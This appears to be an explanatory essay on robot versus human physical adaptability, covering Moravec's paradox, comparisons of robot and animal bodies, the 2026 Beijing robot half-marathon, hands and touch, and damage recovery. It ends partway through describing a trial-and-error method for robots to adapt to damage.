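# Whether machines will match humans in physical adaptability, and when physical automation still needs human oversight

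## What would it mean for a machine to match a human's physical adaptability?

A robot is an engineered machine that senses itself or its surroundings and acts physically on the world. Factories have used robots since the 1960s, and the best robots outdo any person at single feats of strength, speed or precision. But robots mostly lack the human body's combined ability to heal, keep working when hurt and cope with unfamiliar places. Forecasters disagree about when machines will match humans, partly because they have different tests in mind, so two people can watch the same robot and disagree about whether it has matched a human.

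An ordinary warehouse job illustrates the combination. A conveyor has stopped, and a worker walks down the aisle to find out why. The motor hums but the belt does not move, so something is probably stuck. The worker switches off the power, looks underneath and finds a plastic strap wound round a roller, too deep to reach with fingers. The worker hooks it out with a slat from a broken pallet, but scrapes a knuckle on the guard and finishes with the other hand because the first one stings. The worker then goes back to work, and the knuckle heals within a week.

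If asked what they did, the worker would say "I cleared a jam" and leave out nearly everything that made it possible. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi on this gap: "We can know more than we can tell." A programmer cannot easily write rules for a skill that nobody can explain.

The worker drew on four separate abilities. Robustness is the ability to keep working despite knocks, wear, weather and other disturbances, as the worker did after the scrape. Self-repair restores lost function without outside help, by healing material or replacing parts, as the worker's skin did over the week. Compensation means changing behaviour to keep doing the job without repairing the damage, as the worker did by switching hands. Adaptability is the ability to do useful work in new places, with new objects and on new tasks, and the worker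 needed it for both the diagnosis and the slat.

A machine can have one of these and hardly any of the others. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes Flyability's Elios 3, a drone that survives collisions while filming the insides of boilers and mine shafts. The drone is robust but has no hands to clear a blockage. The paper also describes SkildAI's control software, which adjusts a robot's movements when a motor jams or a limb is missing. The software compensates for the damage but does not repair it. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot that bangs its elbow on a cupboard while chopping beef. A sturdy machine with a fixed program would survive the bang but repeat it every time, until the owner moved it or the manufacturer changed the software. A later model would learn from the collisions to chop with its other hand.

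### One task, most tasks, or the same price

Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot, unloads cardboard boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. By the narrowest test, a machine has already matched humans. But Stretch is autonomous only while it unloads, and an employee has to bring it to the right spot.

A stricter test requires the machine to manage most of the physical tasks that people do, including ones its makers never prepared it for. Rivière and Denain regard transfer, a trained robot's success on objects, places or tasks absent from its training, as the main bottleneck. However, they rate each task by whichever robot does it best, so high marks across the board could come from a hundred specialised machines, none of which could clear the jam in the aisle. A factory owner might be content with those machines, but together they would not amount to a single adaptable one.

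It is hard to judge whether a robot matches a person at the same cost. Rivière and Denain put typical robots at three to ten times slower than humans and argue that a 20-hour working day compensates, but it does so only partly. In 20 hours, a robot working at a third of human speed does 6 hours and 40 minutes of human work, and one working at a tenth of human speed does two hours. To equal a single eight-hour shift, the robot can be at most two and a half times slower than the worker. The cost of each properly finished job must also include a share of the machine, its power, its repairs and the wages of anyone who helps it. Speed matters less in a home, where a robot can fold laundry slowly while everyone is out.

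Even a machine that beat people at everything would not necessarily take every job. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, made this argument in 1960, and *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) takes it up. Suppose that computers are a thousand times faster than book-keepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Firms will then use their computers for arithmetic, and stenographers will become a larger share of their staff. Economists call this comparative advantage, meaning that each worker or machine does the work where its relative lead is greatest or its relative lag is smallest. The argument assumes that machines are scarce. Once they are cheap enough to buy for dictation as well, stenographers must accept lower pay or find other work.

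### How a robot works

A robot's sensors, such as cameras and gauges on the joints, take readings. Its control policy is the rule that turns each set of readings into the next commands to the actuators, the motors that move joints and close grippers. The robot repeats this loop for as long as it runs. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) adds three more components: structural materials, a power source and computing fast enough to stop an arm very quickly when a person comes near.

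Engineers can write the policy by hand or have a computer learn it from examples. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes a form of learning from examples in which a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and engineers then train a model on the recordings. One common result is a vision-language-action policy, which Anthropic defines as a pretrained policy that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot-arm motions.

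Policies of this kind are a type of robot foundation model, a large model that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to control robots. The data may be text and images, video, robot simulations or recordings of real robots. Developers hope that a model with broad training will do better at a new job than one trained from scratch. Rivière and Denain cite some evidence for this, a Toyota Research Institute comparison across 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials. An adapted general model did at least as well as single-task specialists on nearly all tasks. But for harder jobs, developers still tune the model on examples of the job itself.

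Robots also differ in how much they do on their own. A scripted robot repeats fixed movements, like a factory arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. A person controls a teleoperated robot from a distance, as surgeons do with robots that may contain no AI. An autonomous robot perceives its surroundings, selects an action and carries it out without human control. Most industrial robots in service are scripted or teleoperated. Film of a teleoperated robot can look exactly like film of an autonomous one. When the company 1X showed its household humanoid Neo watering plants, Rivière and Denain judged that the demonstration did not appear autonomous.

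### Controlled and open places

Simon saw two ways to make a mechanism work in an unpredictable world: "We can adapt organism to environment or environment to organism." Langlois illustrates the choice with the American West. Early explorers crossed it on foot because legs can manage almost any ground. The railway companies flattened the ground and laid tracks, which let locomotives carry far more, far faster, but only along the tracks.

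Most successful automation has been in controlled places, such as fenced warehouse zones and assembly lines, where the owner decides what will be there, keeps it in order and arranges it around the machine. In open places, such as homes, streets and building sites, objects and people turn up without notice and the layout changes. Reported results are better in controlled places, though the figures come from different kinds of evidence. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put warehouse picking above 99% reliability. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) attributes the 88% figure to Stanford's AI Index.

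Whether a workplace is open or controlled is a separate question from how harsh or easy it is. Autonomous vehicles inspect cables on the sea bed, one of the harshest workplaces, because small errors of position rarely do damage there. Rivière and Denain observe that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. So the variety of a place and its tolerance for error both matter, and a kitchen varies a lot and tolerates little error. The people present matter as well. Stanford University's scale runs from factories where robots meet only objects and equipment, through settings with trained workers, to homes and shops, where robots meet the general public.

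### Moravec's paradox

Many machines that can play chess could not deal with the strap in the roller. This reversal of what people expect is called Moravec's paradox, after a passage in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec wrote that computers reach adult level fairly easily on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

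Moravec recalls that when research groups attached cameras and arms to their reasoning programs in the early 1970s, the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. By 1991, two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon University were among the world's hundred best chess players, but a person had to type in the moves. The only machines available to handle the pieces were complicated and unreliable.

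Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, animals have had to see and move to survive, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people do it badly, though they didn't notice how badly until they could compare themselves with computers.

Erdil (2024) argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that a skill's age alone does not explain why it is hard for machines. Basic communication is also old, yet computers pass information to one another far better than people do. In Erdil's view, the skill must also have mattered greatly for survival and reproduction throughout that time. Such skills look easy because nearly everyone has them to a similar degree, and people judge difficulty by how much better the best performers are than the rest.

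Erdil also argues that evolution did not store the skills themselves. The human genome has only some 3 billion base pairs, far too few to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one, so evolution must have supplied the general design and the means of learning, and each child learns the rest. If so, engineers would need to copy the ability to learn a physical skill from little experience, not just the finished skill. Erdil estimates that the brain has roughly the processing power of a single advanced AI chip and infers that its advantage lies in better algorithms for certain tasks, so more computing power may not close the gap.

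A simpler explanation is that people have written down a great deal of reasoning and very little about how to hold a cup. According to Stanford University, a large language model is trained on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), while the largest robot datasets contain at most a million or so recorded episodes. This explanation is compatible with the evolutionary one, but it gives more hope of early progress, because companies can collect more recordings much sooner than they can reproduce whatever evolution found.

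In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) criticises the idea, pointing out that nobody has ever tested it. A fair test would include the thousands of tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers find neither kind interesting. If both kinds are left out, the remaining tasks will be easy for one and hard for the other, whether or not the paradox is true. Narayanan adds that recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed the field around 2012 and 2013.

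This criticism seriously weakens the paradox as a general law and as proof that robots are far off, but it weakens the narrower observation about hands less. Machines have since acquired much of the one-year-old's ability to see, and many can move around reliably on suitable ground. The paradox still holds for handling unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places. Erdil accordingly expected mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to keep their work longer than mathematicians and programmers, and events since 2024 have largely followed that order. It is less clear how long manipulation will remain difficult for machines. The designer of the test in Scientific American had assumed that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but then found robots doing both by vision alone after enough demonstrations.

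### Four jobs under one word

Until a machine passes the stricter tests, people have to do what it can't. This work is usually called "oversight." Strictly, human oversight means that a person watches an automated system, or is on call for it, and has the power to correct or stop it. In practice, people use the word for four jobs that require different skills.

One is teleoperation, described earlier, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. It spares the person travel or danger but saves little labour, since someone is controlling the robot the whole time.

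People also handle exceptions. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows warehouse goods, signals for a person in the rare cases when it cannot handle an item. In remote assistance, a distant person answers the robot's question or suggests a course while the robot keeps control of its movements. An intervention is any occasion when a person must help, correct, free or stop a robot. The rarer and shorter the interventions, the higher the fan-out, which is the number of robots one person can oversee at once. That number can prove too high if a common-cause failure, such as a power cut, makes many robots fail or ask for help at the same moment. A robot can wait for help harmlessly only if it can reach a safe stop, a state it can enter unaided and in which delay does little harm. This is usually possible for a warehouse arm but harder for a drone in mid-air.

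Somebody also has to maintain and repair the machines. Engineers track this with mean time between failures, the average running time before a machine breaks down, and availability, the share of time it is fit to work. A robot that runs for 500 hours between breakdowns and takes 10 hours to repair is available 98% of the time. If the repair takes 100 hours because the technician or spare part is slow to arrive, availability falls to 83%, even though the robot breaks down no more often.

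Finally, someone has the authority to stop the machine and is responsible for what it does, though that person may never touch the controls. Stanford University raises the related concern that users should remain able to override humanoids as they become more autonomous.

These jobs could end at different times. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter flew on Mars without a remote pilot because radio signals take minutes to arrive, but engineers on Earth still planned its flights, and nobody could repair it. In warehouses, by contrast, technicians may well be needed for longer than the people who handle exceptions. Software is already starting to do that exception work. Anthropic finds that newer AI models are better at recognising when a robot policy's next action will fail, although their supervision still reduces performance somewhat on tasks the policy can do alone. Repair is more like clearing the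 jam in the aisle, because the fault is new each time, the space is cramped and a screw may be missing from the last repair. If machines also took over repair, along with the mining and manufacturing behind the spare parts, the result would be self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with the machines and industry to maintain and reproduce themselves without human labour.

Machines may learn to steer, answer and mend, but people grant authority, and a person will hold it for as long as they insist on that. Even a robot that never needed help could have an owner with the right to switch it off and the duty to pay for what it breaks.

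## Where are robot bodies already better than animal bodies, and where are they worse?

Running is the easiest physical skill to compare between animals and robots because biologists and engineers have both measured it for decades. *Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024) compares legged animals with legged robots, first as whole runners and then part by part. As whole runners, animals did better on range, agility and robustness. Robots lose speed and range steeply under a large load, whereas a rhinoceros beetle can carry 30 times its own weight without tiring. Robots that are quick in a straight line may be poor at everything else. CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals* (2024) describes HAMR-Jr, a robot small enough to sit on a penny, which sprints forwards and backwards but does worse sideways and on bumpy ground. A cockroach can run over porcelain, dirt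 and gravel, and up walls.

To find out why, the researchers divided each runner into five parts: a power supply, a frame, actuators (muscles or motors), sensors and a control system. They took measurements from published studies of representative animals and robots, and excluded anything that no self-contained runner uses, such as spider silk and nuclear reactors. They did not calculate an overall score because they found no principled way to weight such different measures. Most of the main figures below come from Burden (2024), in *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots*. Torque is turning force at a joint, and strain is the fraction by which a material stretches.

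| Part | Measure | Animals | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Energy stored per kg | Fat: 6.7 kWh | Battery: 0.2 kWh; petrol engine: 2.7 kWh |
| Power | Power delivered per kg | 1.2 kW | Battery: 10.9 kW; petrol engine: 0.2 kW |
| Frame | Stiffness for its density (MPa m³/kg) | Bone: 9.7 | Carbon fibre: 71; aluminium: 28 |
| Frame | Strength for its density (kPa m³/kg) | Bone: 85 | Carbon fibre: 516; steel: 172 |
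| Actuation | Peak torque per kg | 6–133 Nm | Electric motor: 14–164 Nm |
| Actuation | Power per kg | 50–350 W | Bare electric motor: 1,000–10,000 W |
| Sensing | Smallest strain detected | 1 part in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 part in 100 million to 1 in 100 billion |
| Sensing | Touch and stretch sensors | Human: 25,000–250,000 | Usually under 100 |
| Control | Signal delay, as a share of one limb swing | 0.4% | 0.0005% |
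| Control | Neurons | 1 million to 86 billion | Brain-like chips: 10,000 to 1 million |

Machines lead in most rows. The frame figures are for a limb modelled as a thin-walled tube, a shape that bones, insect legs and robot struts share. Under load, a tube can crush if its material is too weak or buckle if it is not stiff enough, and carbon fibre resists both far better than bone of the same weight. Tendon is a better spring than carbon fibre, but Kevlar and natural rubber store more energy still. Bone's fine internal structure stops cracks from spreading, an advantage not included in these measures.

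Eyes and cameras are about equal. The best of each can detect a single photon, and a human eye has about as many light receptors as a 100-megapixel phone camera has pixels. Individual artificial sensors for touch and strain are far more sensitive than living ones, but animals have vastly more sensors.

Slow nerves are a handicap for a running animal, because a small lean grows into a fall unless something corrects it. Control theory sets a minimum on the information needed for that correction. If the error doubles between one correction and the next, the controller must receive at least one bit each time. The general minimum is H = log₂|det A|, where the matrix A describes how the unstable errors grow from step to step. No controller can keep the body up with less than H, and even with more, some error remains and longer delays increase it. Burden and colleagues suggest that animals compensate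 by predicting how their own bodies will move. Brains are also much larger than the brain-like chips in the comparison, but it is unclear how much that helps with running, since some parasitic wasps fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400 neurons.

### Why the researchers blamed integration

If robot parts are mostly as good as animal parts or better, inferior parts cannot explain most of the gap in performance. Burden and colleagues imagined a runner with the best of everything: fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones, muscle, sensors all over the body, fast cables and an enormous artificial brain. They suspect that even a computer simulation of this runner, with unbreakable limbs and perfect information, would be less agile and robust than a real animal. They concluded by elimination that engineers do not yet know how to combine good parts into a robot that works well, or how to control it.

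The researchers name four obstacles. Engineers lack agreed measures of agility and robustness, so they cannot optimise for either. Improving one part can make another worse, as when a stronger motor makes a leg heavier. Parts also behave in new ways when joined, and engineers can discover these only by joining them. Finally, there are far too many possible combinations to try one by one. The researchers propose that engineers perfect small groups of parts, such as a motor, spring and force sensor in a single joint, before building the whole robot.

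One step in the argument is weak because nobody ran the simulation. "Integration" is also a broad diagnosis. If a simulated runner with ideal motors and unlimited computing power still moved badly, it would mainly lack a good control policy, which is more a software problem than a mechanical one. But the diagnosis implies that robots should be able to get much faster without better motors, and engineers can check that.

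### Muscle and motor

*Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) notes, citing earlier work, that robot motors already surpass muscle in power density (power per kilogram) and peak torque, yet robots still run more slowly than animals. The paper's formula for the top speed of mammals is v = 25.5m^0.26(1 − e^(−22m^−0.6)), with mass m in kilograms and speed v in kilometres per hour. It gives about 60 km/h, or 16.6 metres per second, for a 36 kg animal. The paper's four-legged robot, BP2, also weighs 36 kg, and its best outdoor speed is 10.74 metres per second, a record for a four-legged robot.

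Both observations can be true, partly because the usual power figures describe a bare motor. A bare motor spins too fast for a leg, so it needs gears to convert speed into torque, and often a spring to cushion each footfall, which add weight. The three geared joints with springs that Burden lists deliver 94, 329 and 426 watts per kilogram, about the same range as muscle. Gears do increase torque, from 14 newton-metres per kilogram in a motor without gears to 164 in an artificial ankle, compared with 133 for human elbow muscles.

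Fast running also requires brief bursts of very high torque. At 10 metres per second, BP2's thigh has to switch from swinging backwards to forwards almost at once. Tao and colleagues calculate that this takes about 250 newton-metres, two and a half times the motor's peak torque. A bigger motor would add weight and might need a stronger, heavier leg, which would take still more torque to swing.

The team got the missing torque from the rest of the body. In 1665 Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks on one beam fell into step, because each pendulum moved the beam slightly, which moved the other pendulum. BP2's trunk links its legs in the same way. When one leg speeds up or slows down, it pushes on the trunk, which pushes on the other legs. The designers optimised the gait and the hardware together, and the resulting pushes came when the motors most needed extra torque. Most designers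 make robot legs as light as they can, but here some weight in the legs was useful, as it is in cheetahs and greyhounds.

BP2's top speed was about 65% higher than that of HOUND, an earlier electric robot that reached 6.5 metres per second with similar motor power. BP2's hind legs drew peaks of 1,620 and 1,765 watts, while HOUND's peak motor power was about 1,706 watts. The two robots differ in other ways, and the theory behind BP2 covers only running in a straight line on smooth ground. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that the arrangement of parts had been limiting robots' speed.

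Muscle still accelerates a body faster from the start. Over the first five metres, the robot BP2 accelerated at 2.38 metres per second squared, against 4.8 for a trained sprinter and 2.8 for untrained adults. It finished 100 metres in 12.2 seconds, one second behind the sprinter and almost four ahead of the untrained adults. It held its speed better than any of them, but heat limits how long it can do so. On a treadmill it stayed above 10 metres per second for 86 seconds, while its hardest-working hip joint warmed by about 1.8°C every second. Motors produce less torque when hot, and eventually the robot has none left over for keeping its balance.

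### The Beijing half-marathon

On 19 April 2026 Lightning, a humanoid robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor, ran a half-marathon in Beijing's E-Town district in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human record, which Jacob Kiplimo had set in Lisbon a month earlier, was 57:20. Lightning navigated autonomously. At the first Beijing race, in 2025, the best robot took 2:40:42, and China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that operators had to guide the robots throughout. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that another Honor robot finished the 2026 race in 48:19 under remote control. The rules multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2, so its adjusted time was about 57:59.

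The course was a real road with varied terrain, but it contained few surprises. Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) counts more than ten types of terrain, including slopes, curves and narrow sections, and 李 (2026) adds manhole covers, sharp bends and alternating hard and soft surfaces. However, the robots started 30 seconds apart and kept to a separate lane from the 12,000 human runners. The teams had also rehearsed the route, and support crews followed the robots, according to Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026). The winner could also use satellite positioning. 季's *一年时间，谁给机器人喂了“科技猛药”* (2026) lists centimetre-level positioning from China's Beidou satellites among the technologies that made autonomous running possible.

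The organisers allowed some human help. *2026北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松将实现人机共跑* (孙, 2025) reported the rules four months before the race. Operators of remote-controlled robots had to stay in vehicles unless they needed to get out, and people were banned from following on foot. Autonomous teams could intervene only in four specified situations. A judge in a golf cart accompanied each robot and recorded penalties and battery swaps. Since swaps were allowed, a finishing time does not prove that a robot can run 21 kilometres on one charge.

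Lightning, the fastest robot in the autonomous class, also needed help. It hit a barricade in the last stretch and fell, and people helped it up, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) credits the robot with recovering from the collision. That gives it too much credit, since the same article mentions the staff who got it back on its feet. Without their intervention, Lightning might not have finished.

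季 reports that, by the organisers' count, 47 of 102 teams completed the course, compared with 6 of 20 the year before. Of those finishers, 18 ran autonomously and 29 by remote control. If 38% of entries were autonomous, as the organisers told Scientific American, then about 46% of each group finished. Removing the human pilot apparently did not make failure more likely, but teams chose their own category, so the more capable ones may have entered as autonomous.

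Roboticists who spoke to Scientific American disagreed about how much the race mattered. Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, called it a publicity stunt. He objects that people mistake performance for competence. A person who runs a half-marathon probably also has the balance, eyesight and resilience to do many other things, but nobody can infer that about a robot. Alan Fern of Oregon State University accepted that Lightning was autonomous, but compared it to a car that can only follow its lane. He thought an interesting test would be whether the robot could get through an unfamiliar, crowded market without hitting anyone. Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, was more favourable and thought robotics had reached the scale at which the hard work could begin.

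The race is strong evidence of durability and a good running gait, but weak evidence of adaptability, because the organisers and teams had removed most of what a robot would have had to adapt to. It also doesn't overturn Burden and colleagues' conclusion. They compared robots with animals generally, and humans are not especially fast animals. More importantly, much of the year's improvement came from making existing parts work together. Fern attributed it to engineering and investment rather than any scientific advance. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, identified heat as the bottleneck over long distances. Honor pumped more than four litres of coolant a minute through Lightning, and gave it large hip and knee motors, light shins and feet, and arms just big enough for balance.

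Shorter races have since produced an example of how a robot's parts affect one another. Engineers at the Beijing company X-Humanoid designed a robot to swing its arms like a human sprinter, but during training in simulation it learned instead to run with its hands near its face. Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) reports the company's explanation that fast arm swings overheat the shoulder joints and use so much energy that the robot cannot complete 400 metres. An automatic search found this solution, which suggests that computing power can reduce the difficulty of trying so many combinations.

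At the same games, in August 2026, another humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58. Its average speed of 11.6 metres per second was higher than BP2's best outdoors. Global Times' preview of the final lists five other runs under Bolt's time in the earlier rounds. But Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026) describes robots that collapsed at the starting gun and others that could not brake and hit the wall beyond the finish. Tang Jian, chief technology officer at the centre that built the winner, gave current humanoids 60 points out of 100, with the rest depending on stable control over long periods.

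### Energy and endurance

Animals' clearest advantage in the table is stored energy. A kilogram of fat holds 39.5 megajoules. Burden multiplies this by 0.87, because part of each fat cell is not fuel, and by 0.7, the share the body converts into ATP, the molecule that drives muscle. The result is 6.7 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, about 33 times the figure for a robot's battery, though the main article says 50 times.

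Both ratios make the animal look better than it is, because they ignore the energy lost in producing movement. Burden and colleagues estimate that muscle is around 30% efficient, while motors can reach 90% or more. After those losses, a kilogram of fat yields about 2 kilowatt-hours of movement and a kilogram of battery about 0.18, so fat's advantage falls to about 11 times. Petrol then looks slightly better than fat. BigDog, a 109 kg petrol-driven robot, got 2.7 kilowatt-hours of engine output from each kilogram of fuel and tank, though it lost some of that in its hydraulics.

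People also carry a lot of fuel. By Burden's formula, a 100 kg person has 18 kg of fat, enough for about 120 kilowatt-hours before losses in muscle. Four typical four-legged robots carried an average of 2.9 kg of batteries, which store roughly half a kilowatt-hour.

A robot built only for efficiency can travel far on little energy. Nautilus' *Why Animals Run Faster than Robots* (2024) describes Cornell University's Ranger, a walking robot without knees that covered 65 kilometres on one charge in 30 hours and 49 minutes. If its 2.3 kg of batteries stored 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, it used about 15 watts. Per kilogram and per kilometre, it needed half as much energy as a walking human. But it walked on a smooth track, and a small stone could have tripped it. Wildebeest, by contrast, migrate for thousands of kilometres over rough terrain, as Max Donelan, one of Burden's co-authors, notes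 in Popular Science's *Why animals run faster than their robot doppelgängers… for now*.

Powering a robot for a working day is harder than powering it for a race. If a 70 kg humanoid used 500 watts on average and batteries made up 9% of its weight, as they did in the four-legged robots, it would run for about two and a half hours on one charge. An eight-hour shift without recharging would require 20 kg of batteries. With the smaller battery and one-hour recharges, the robot could work about 17 hours in 24, not the 20 that Rivière and Denain assume when they argue that long hours make up for slowness. Swapping batteries would recover most of the lost time, but a person or machine would have to swap them.

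Human refuelling has limits too. Burden and colleagues report that digestion restricts people who run every day for 100 days to about 40 kilometres a day. But a worker can eat lunch almost anywhere, and can miss it and still finish the shift, whereas a robot with a flat battery stops. This hardly matters in a factory with power at every station, but on a remote building site or after an earthquake it could determine whether the robot is any use.

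### Hands and touch

Robot bodies are furthest behind in the hands, which matter more than legs for most physical work. A human hand and wrist can make more than twenty separate joint movements, while the simple two-fingered gripper on many robots can only open and close. Many of the muscles that move the fingers are in the forearm and pull on them through tendons, which keeps the hand slim. An engineer can copy this arrangement with cables, which stretch and wear, or put motors in the hand, where there is little room. Burden and colleagues note that muscle comes in almost any shape and can add movement wherever the body needs it. They also note that very small electric motors produce less torque and power for their weight. They were discussing insect-sized robots, but robot fingers have a milder version of the same problem.

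A hand must also control how hard it presses. An electric motor's torque is proportional to its current, so a robot can estimate its grip force from the current alone if the gears turn easily in both directions. But the high gear ratios that make a small motor strong enough also add friction, which makes a light touch hard to detect. A spring between the motor and the finger gives a better measurement, because the force can be calculated from how far the spring stretches, but it takes up space and makes the finger slower to respond.

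Sensors in a robot's skin would measure contact directly, as they do in people. Burden and colleagues say humans have roughly 200,000 touch receptors and 50,000 stretch receptors, but their supplement lists 20,000 and 5,000. The higher count of touch receptors is more plausible for a whole body, since a standard estimate puts about 17,000 in the hairless skin of a single hand. Robots often have just one angle sensor per joint. Engineers can now make sensitive devices, but it is still difficult to fit thousands of them into a soft, curved surface, wire them up and interpret their signals.

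Touch sensors are also hard to make durable. The most delicate ones sit in the fingertips, which wear the most because they rub against everything the hand picks up. Human skin replaces itself, and people don't notice losing a few of its thousands of receptors. But in a robot finger with only a few sensors, one broken wire can remove the sense of touch altogether.

Brooks built an argument on this gap in a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Several companies hoped to teach humanoids to use their hands by training models on video of people at work. Brooks replied that video leaves out most of what the hands are doing. It shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press, or the slight slip that makes a person tighten their grip. He cites an experiment in which a person who could easily light a match fumbled once an anaesthetic had numbed their fingertips,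 although their sight and finger movement were unaffected.

Brooks argues that more video would still lack crucial information about touch. Supporters of video training point to speech recognition, image recognition and language models, in which learning from huge datasets beat hand-built rules. Brooks thinks these successes support his view because they depended on how the data was recorded. Engineers had spent decades learning to record sound and pictures in forms that kept what people hear and see, and language was already written down, but no comparable tradition exists for touch.

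The best counter-evidence comes from robots that work without touch sensors, such as those that learned from demonstrations to turn keys and spread peanut butter using only vision. This is probably possible because cameras can capture some effects of force, such as bread sagging under a knife, and because a person steered the robot itself during the demonstrations, so the recordings included its movements and commands. If the operator tells the arm to go slightly below the surface of the bread, the arm presses down, and the model can learn to give the same command without measuring the pressure. Video of human hands contains no such commands. These results refute the view that dexterous work always needs touch sensors, but they do little to weaken Brooks's narrower claim about video.

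Robots with a sense of touch also challenge Brooks's forecast, because they can supply the touch data that the video lacks. Amazon gave its warehouse arm Vulcan force sensors to feel contact as it pushed goods into crowded fabric bins. Figure announced in October 2025 that the fingertips of its Figure 03 humanoid could detect a force equal to the weight of three grams. Both companies evidently think touch is worth paying for, which supports Brooks on what hands need but makes the shortage of touch data look less permanent. Sensitive fingertips alone don't make a hand skilled, however. At the August games, according to Yicai Global, an engineer from the robot maker Unitree listed failed grasps among the typical problems robots face in complex surroundings.

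Vision helps least when the hand or the machinery hides the object, as when a person finds a key in a pocket or starts a nut on a bolt behind a panel. The warehouse worker who used a wooden slat to hook a strap off a roller could feel when the slat caught the strap. A film of the repair would show the arm moving and the strap coming loose, but not what the worker felt.

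## What happens when a body or a robot is damaged?

A warehouse worker's injured knuckle can heal within a week without any effort from the worker, but a robot's worn gear stays worn until somebody replaces it. Robots can now limp when damaged, as injured animals do, and those with four or six legs do it well. To recover from damage in nearly any other way, they depend on people to replace parts.

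### How living bodies repair themselves

Skin heals in four overlapping stages. First, blood vessels narrow and platelets plug the wound, while a protein called fibrin forms a mesh that holds the clot together. During the second stage, inflammation, the wound becomes red and swollen as white blood cells arrive, kill bacteria and clear away damaged tissue. According to *Traditional Chinese medicine for hypertrophic scars*, a review of treatments for raised scars, clotting and inflammation usually take three days. Next, cells called fibroblasts fill the wound with collagen, the main structural protein of skin, while new blood vessels grow and fresh skin closes over the top. Finally, the body reorganises and strengthens the new tissue over months.

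Bodies also maintain themselves when nothing has gone wrong. Up to a point, a leg gets stronger with use, unlike a gearbox, which only wears out. Cells in bone dissolve old bone and lay down new, replacing about a tenth of an adult's skeleton each year. They build more where the load is greatest, which is why tennis players have thicker bones in the arm that holds the racket. Muscle fibres thicken when a person works them hard and shrink when the person stops. The body also replaces its red blood cells about every four months and most of the cells lining the gut in less than a week.

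Healed tissue is usually inferior to the original. *Platelet Rich Plasma* calls this repair and distinguishes it from regeneration, which would copy the original exactly. Human skin heals mostly by repair, and a scar regains at most around 80% of the strength of unbroken skin. Salamanders can regrow a leg, but no person has regrown a limb. A broken arm takes six weeks or more to mend, adults replace hardly any of their brain cells, and tooth enamel never grows back. *MXene Chemistries for Biomedicine* lists ageing, diabetes, poor nutrition, infection and smoking among the things that impair healing.

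People also rely on outside help more than the word "self-repair" suggests. *Emerging stimuli-responsive hydrogels for enhancing chronic wound healing* cites a finding that more than 5% of simple hand cuts became infected even after treatment in an emergency department. Many more injuries would cripple or kill without stitches, plaster casts and antibiotics, so a robot repaired by a technician should be compared with a person treated by a doctor.

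### Learning to limp

An injured animal starts moving again before it has healed. A dog that loses a leg soon learns to run on three. Engineers long tried to give robots this ability by listing the likely faults and writing a plan for each. The robot first needed expensive sensors to diagnose itself, and it could not adapt if the diagnosis was wrong or the fault was not on the list.

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, replaced the diagnosis with trial and error. Their main robot had six legs and 18 motors, and the method worked like this:

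1. The engineers describe each gait by the share of time that each leg touches the ground. Five possible values for each of six legs give 5⁶, or 15,625, kinds of gait.
2. Before the robot goes to work, a computer simulates millions of gaits on an undamaged body and keeps the fastest of each kind. The result is a map of about 13,000 gaits with their predicted speeds.
3. When the robot notices that it has slowed down, it picks a gait from the map that should be fast, or whose speed is very uncertain, and tries it for a few seconds.
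4. It measures its speed, then corrects the prediction for that gait and, to a lesser degree, for similar ones.
5. It repeats the trials until one gait beats 90% of the best speed that the map still predicts for any gait.

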